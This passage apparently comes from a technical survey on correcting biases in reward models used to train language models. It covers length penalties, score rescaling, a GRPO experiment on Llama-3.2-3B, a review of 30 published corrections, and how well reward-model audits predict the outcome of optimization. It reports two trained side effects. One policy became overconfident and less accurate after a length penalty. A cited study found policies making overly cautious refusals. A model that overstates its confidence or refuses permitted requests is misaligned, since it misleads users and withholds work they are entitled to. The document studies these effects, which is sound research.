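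Multiplying the corrected reward by $\sqrt{4.6/2} \approx 1.52$ brings the divergence back to 0.144. Average quality is then 0.379, up from 0.325 under the original reward, while average confidence is 0.379, almost the same as the 0.375 before the correction. The correction therefore helps when the divergence from the reference model is held equal, and the whole loss of true reward in this example came from weaker optimization.

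Restoring the scale does not always turn a loss into a gain. In the overcorrection case, where length correlates at 0.5 with quality and not at all with confidence, average quality still falls from 0.375 to 0.354 at equal divergence, because length was a useful sign of quality.

Lamparth and colleagues propose a version of the correction that restores the root-mean-square size of the scores on the audit distribution. If the features are uncorrelated on that distribution, this rescaling multiplies the corrected reward by only 1.22, and average quality in the example with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 becomes 0.306. The rescaling removes most of the apparent harm. Some remains because the scores vary more among the reference model's responses than among the audited ones.

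A correction can also make the scores vary more. If length has a weight of 0.5 and correlations of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality, removing the length term raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2. A pure change of scale doesn't affect ranking accuracy, but a developer can check for one by reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, along with each optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

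### Subtracting only part of the credit

When a full correction lowers the true reward, a smaller one may still help. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing

$$r - c\,g_i\phi_i$$

for several values of $c$ between 0 and 1, with β fixed. If any of these rewards produces a better policy than the original reward, the full correction was too large. Suppose answers are best at 300 tokens, and the policy averages 400 tokens without a correction and 150 with the full one. Subtracting half the credit might bring the average to about 275 tokens, which is better than either.

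If no partial correction helps, the correction may have removed useful information that the feature carried, but a change in the scale of the reward can produce the same result. In the linear example with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, the true reward is $0.325 - 0.075c$, so every partial correction looks harmful, but the full correction improved quality once the policies were equally far from the reference model. Repeating the test at several values of β would help distinguish lost information from weaker optimization.

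### A length penalty during training

The theory shows that a correction can change features it does not target. To see whether this happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was

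$$r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100},$$

with a penalty λ of 0, 4 or 8. They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each penalty, which makes twelve runs in total. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, β was 0.02, and no response could exceed 256 tokens during training.

They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. A separate language model graded the answers. They also checked general ability with multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

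| Average over four runs (95% interval) | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
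| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but with λ = 8 the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. With λ = 4, the changes were in the same direction but mostly within the margin of error.

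Lamparth and colleagues classify the result with λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution. They reason that uncertain models hedge, which makes answers longer, and that reward models tend to prefer confident answers. A length penalty would then discourage hedging without reducing the reward for confidence.

The harm is clear, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with λ = 8. About four fifths of the increase in this gap came from lower accuracy and only one fifth from higher stated confidence.

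The researchers also did not measure whether stated confidence raised the reward model's scores on the policy's responses. They suggest regressing those scores on stated confidence within each prompt, controlling for length. Without that regression, other explanations remain possible. For example, the penalty may have taught the policy to give brief guesses, which would hurt less on MMLU, where the whole answer is one letter. The researchers did not check whether the policy refused more questions, although they consider this unlikely to explain the results. Two measures of sycophancy showed no consistent trend.

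The penalty was also a fixed number, not an estimate of how much the reward model actually rewarded length. The model may have rewarded length only slightly, since training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the same model's scores had a correlation of just +0.134 with length in the best-of-N experiments on general instructions. So a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens may have done much more than remove a bias. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can damage accuracy, but subtracting an estimated coefficient might do less harm or none.

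The trained policies were probably also far from the optimum that the theorems describe. At λ = 8, the formula for that optimum divides the odds of a response by about 55 for each additional token, which would make answers extremely short, but average length fell by only 17%. The comparison is rough because GRPO normally rescales the rewards within each group of responses, but it suggests that the outcome depends on when training stops as well as on the reward.

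Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that reported a different side effect after applying the same kind of penalty to three other language models with a different reward model. Win rates still declined late in training, which the researchers attributed to overly cautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often the penalized and unpenalized policies refused. If both findings are right, a length penalty can make one model overconfident and another too cautious, so tracking a single expected side effect is not enough.

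### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing reward-model biases and found none that reported enough to establish a successful mitigation by their definition.

| Evidence about the optimized policy | Works |
|---|---|
| The true reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The true reward rose, but other spurious features were not adequately tracked | 12 |
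| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on the true reward | 13 |

Here, "true reward" means the substitute each work used for it, such as a judge's preferences or test accuracy. In two of the five works with a failure, the original results were favorable, and the failure appeared only in the best-of-N re-evaluation described earlier, where most losses were small.

The papers' own results include the other failures. In *A Long Way to Go*, balancing the training data by length lowered a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On another dataset, balancing barely reduced the correlation between reward and length, from 0.67 to 0.62, and a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one in only 44% of comparisons. A length penalty in direct preference optimization lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 56%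 to 45% at one setting of β, but each setting had only one training run.

Several works with favorable results come close to the required evidence. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, tracked both length and refusals of harmless requests. Their corrected reward model selected refusals 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the original did. Zhao and colleagues found higher length-controlled win rates in all seven settings, but did not check whether the responses became more confident or more sycophantic. No work in the survey measured the confidence of an optimized policy.

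Missing measurements are not evidence that a correction failed, and the definition of success is strict. It requires every other spurious feature to keep the same average, so a correction that improves quality and also makes the answers slightly less sycophantic would count as contaminated, even though many developers would be happy with it. Readers of these works usually cannot tell whether a side effect occurred, which is the more useful finding.

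### How well audits predict the result of optimization

Audits would still be valuable if their results usually agreed with those of optimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten reward models trained on the same kind of data, each with a different share of the human choices randomly reversed. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gives 90 pairs.

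For each pair, they optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model against the substitute and measured how much the designated true reward improved. They divided this by the improvement from optimizing the true reward directly. Higher accuracy on RewardBench generally went with a higher ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty.

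These correlations are substantial, so an audit can help a developer avoid a poor reward model. It is less reliable for choosing between good ones, because reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. Wen and colleagues also recorded the rank of the policy trained with the most accurate substitute. Under PPO, the average of one divided by that rank was 0.52, about the same as if the policy had always come second out of nine.

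*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when a policy's own responses differ substantially from the benchmark's. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, however, switching to responses from the language model that would be optimized lowered the correlation for best-of-N selection from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65. Those responses came from the model before optimization, so the experiments do not show what happens when the analyst measures the optimized policy itself.

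The quality of the compared responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of high-quality and middling responses, while for best-of-N selection, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimizes more aggressively and so moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses.

The topic of the prompts mattered too. With best-of-N selection, accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on ordinary chat correlated at only 0.29. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with results on mathematics.

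Giving more weight to harmful ranking mistakes can also improve an audit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes do no harm during training and others even help, and it proposes accuracy measures that account for this. Across three families of language models, these measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

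None of these experiments compared a reward model with a corrected version of itself. Random label errors make a reward model worse in general, while a length correction changes how one feature affects its scores and may hardly affect its accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues corrected their reward model for length, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but the length-controlled win rate rose, an improvement that accuracy alone gave no reason to expect.
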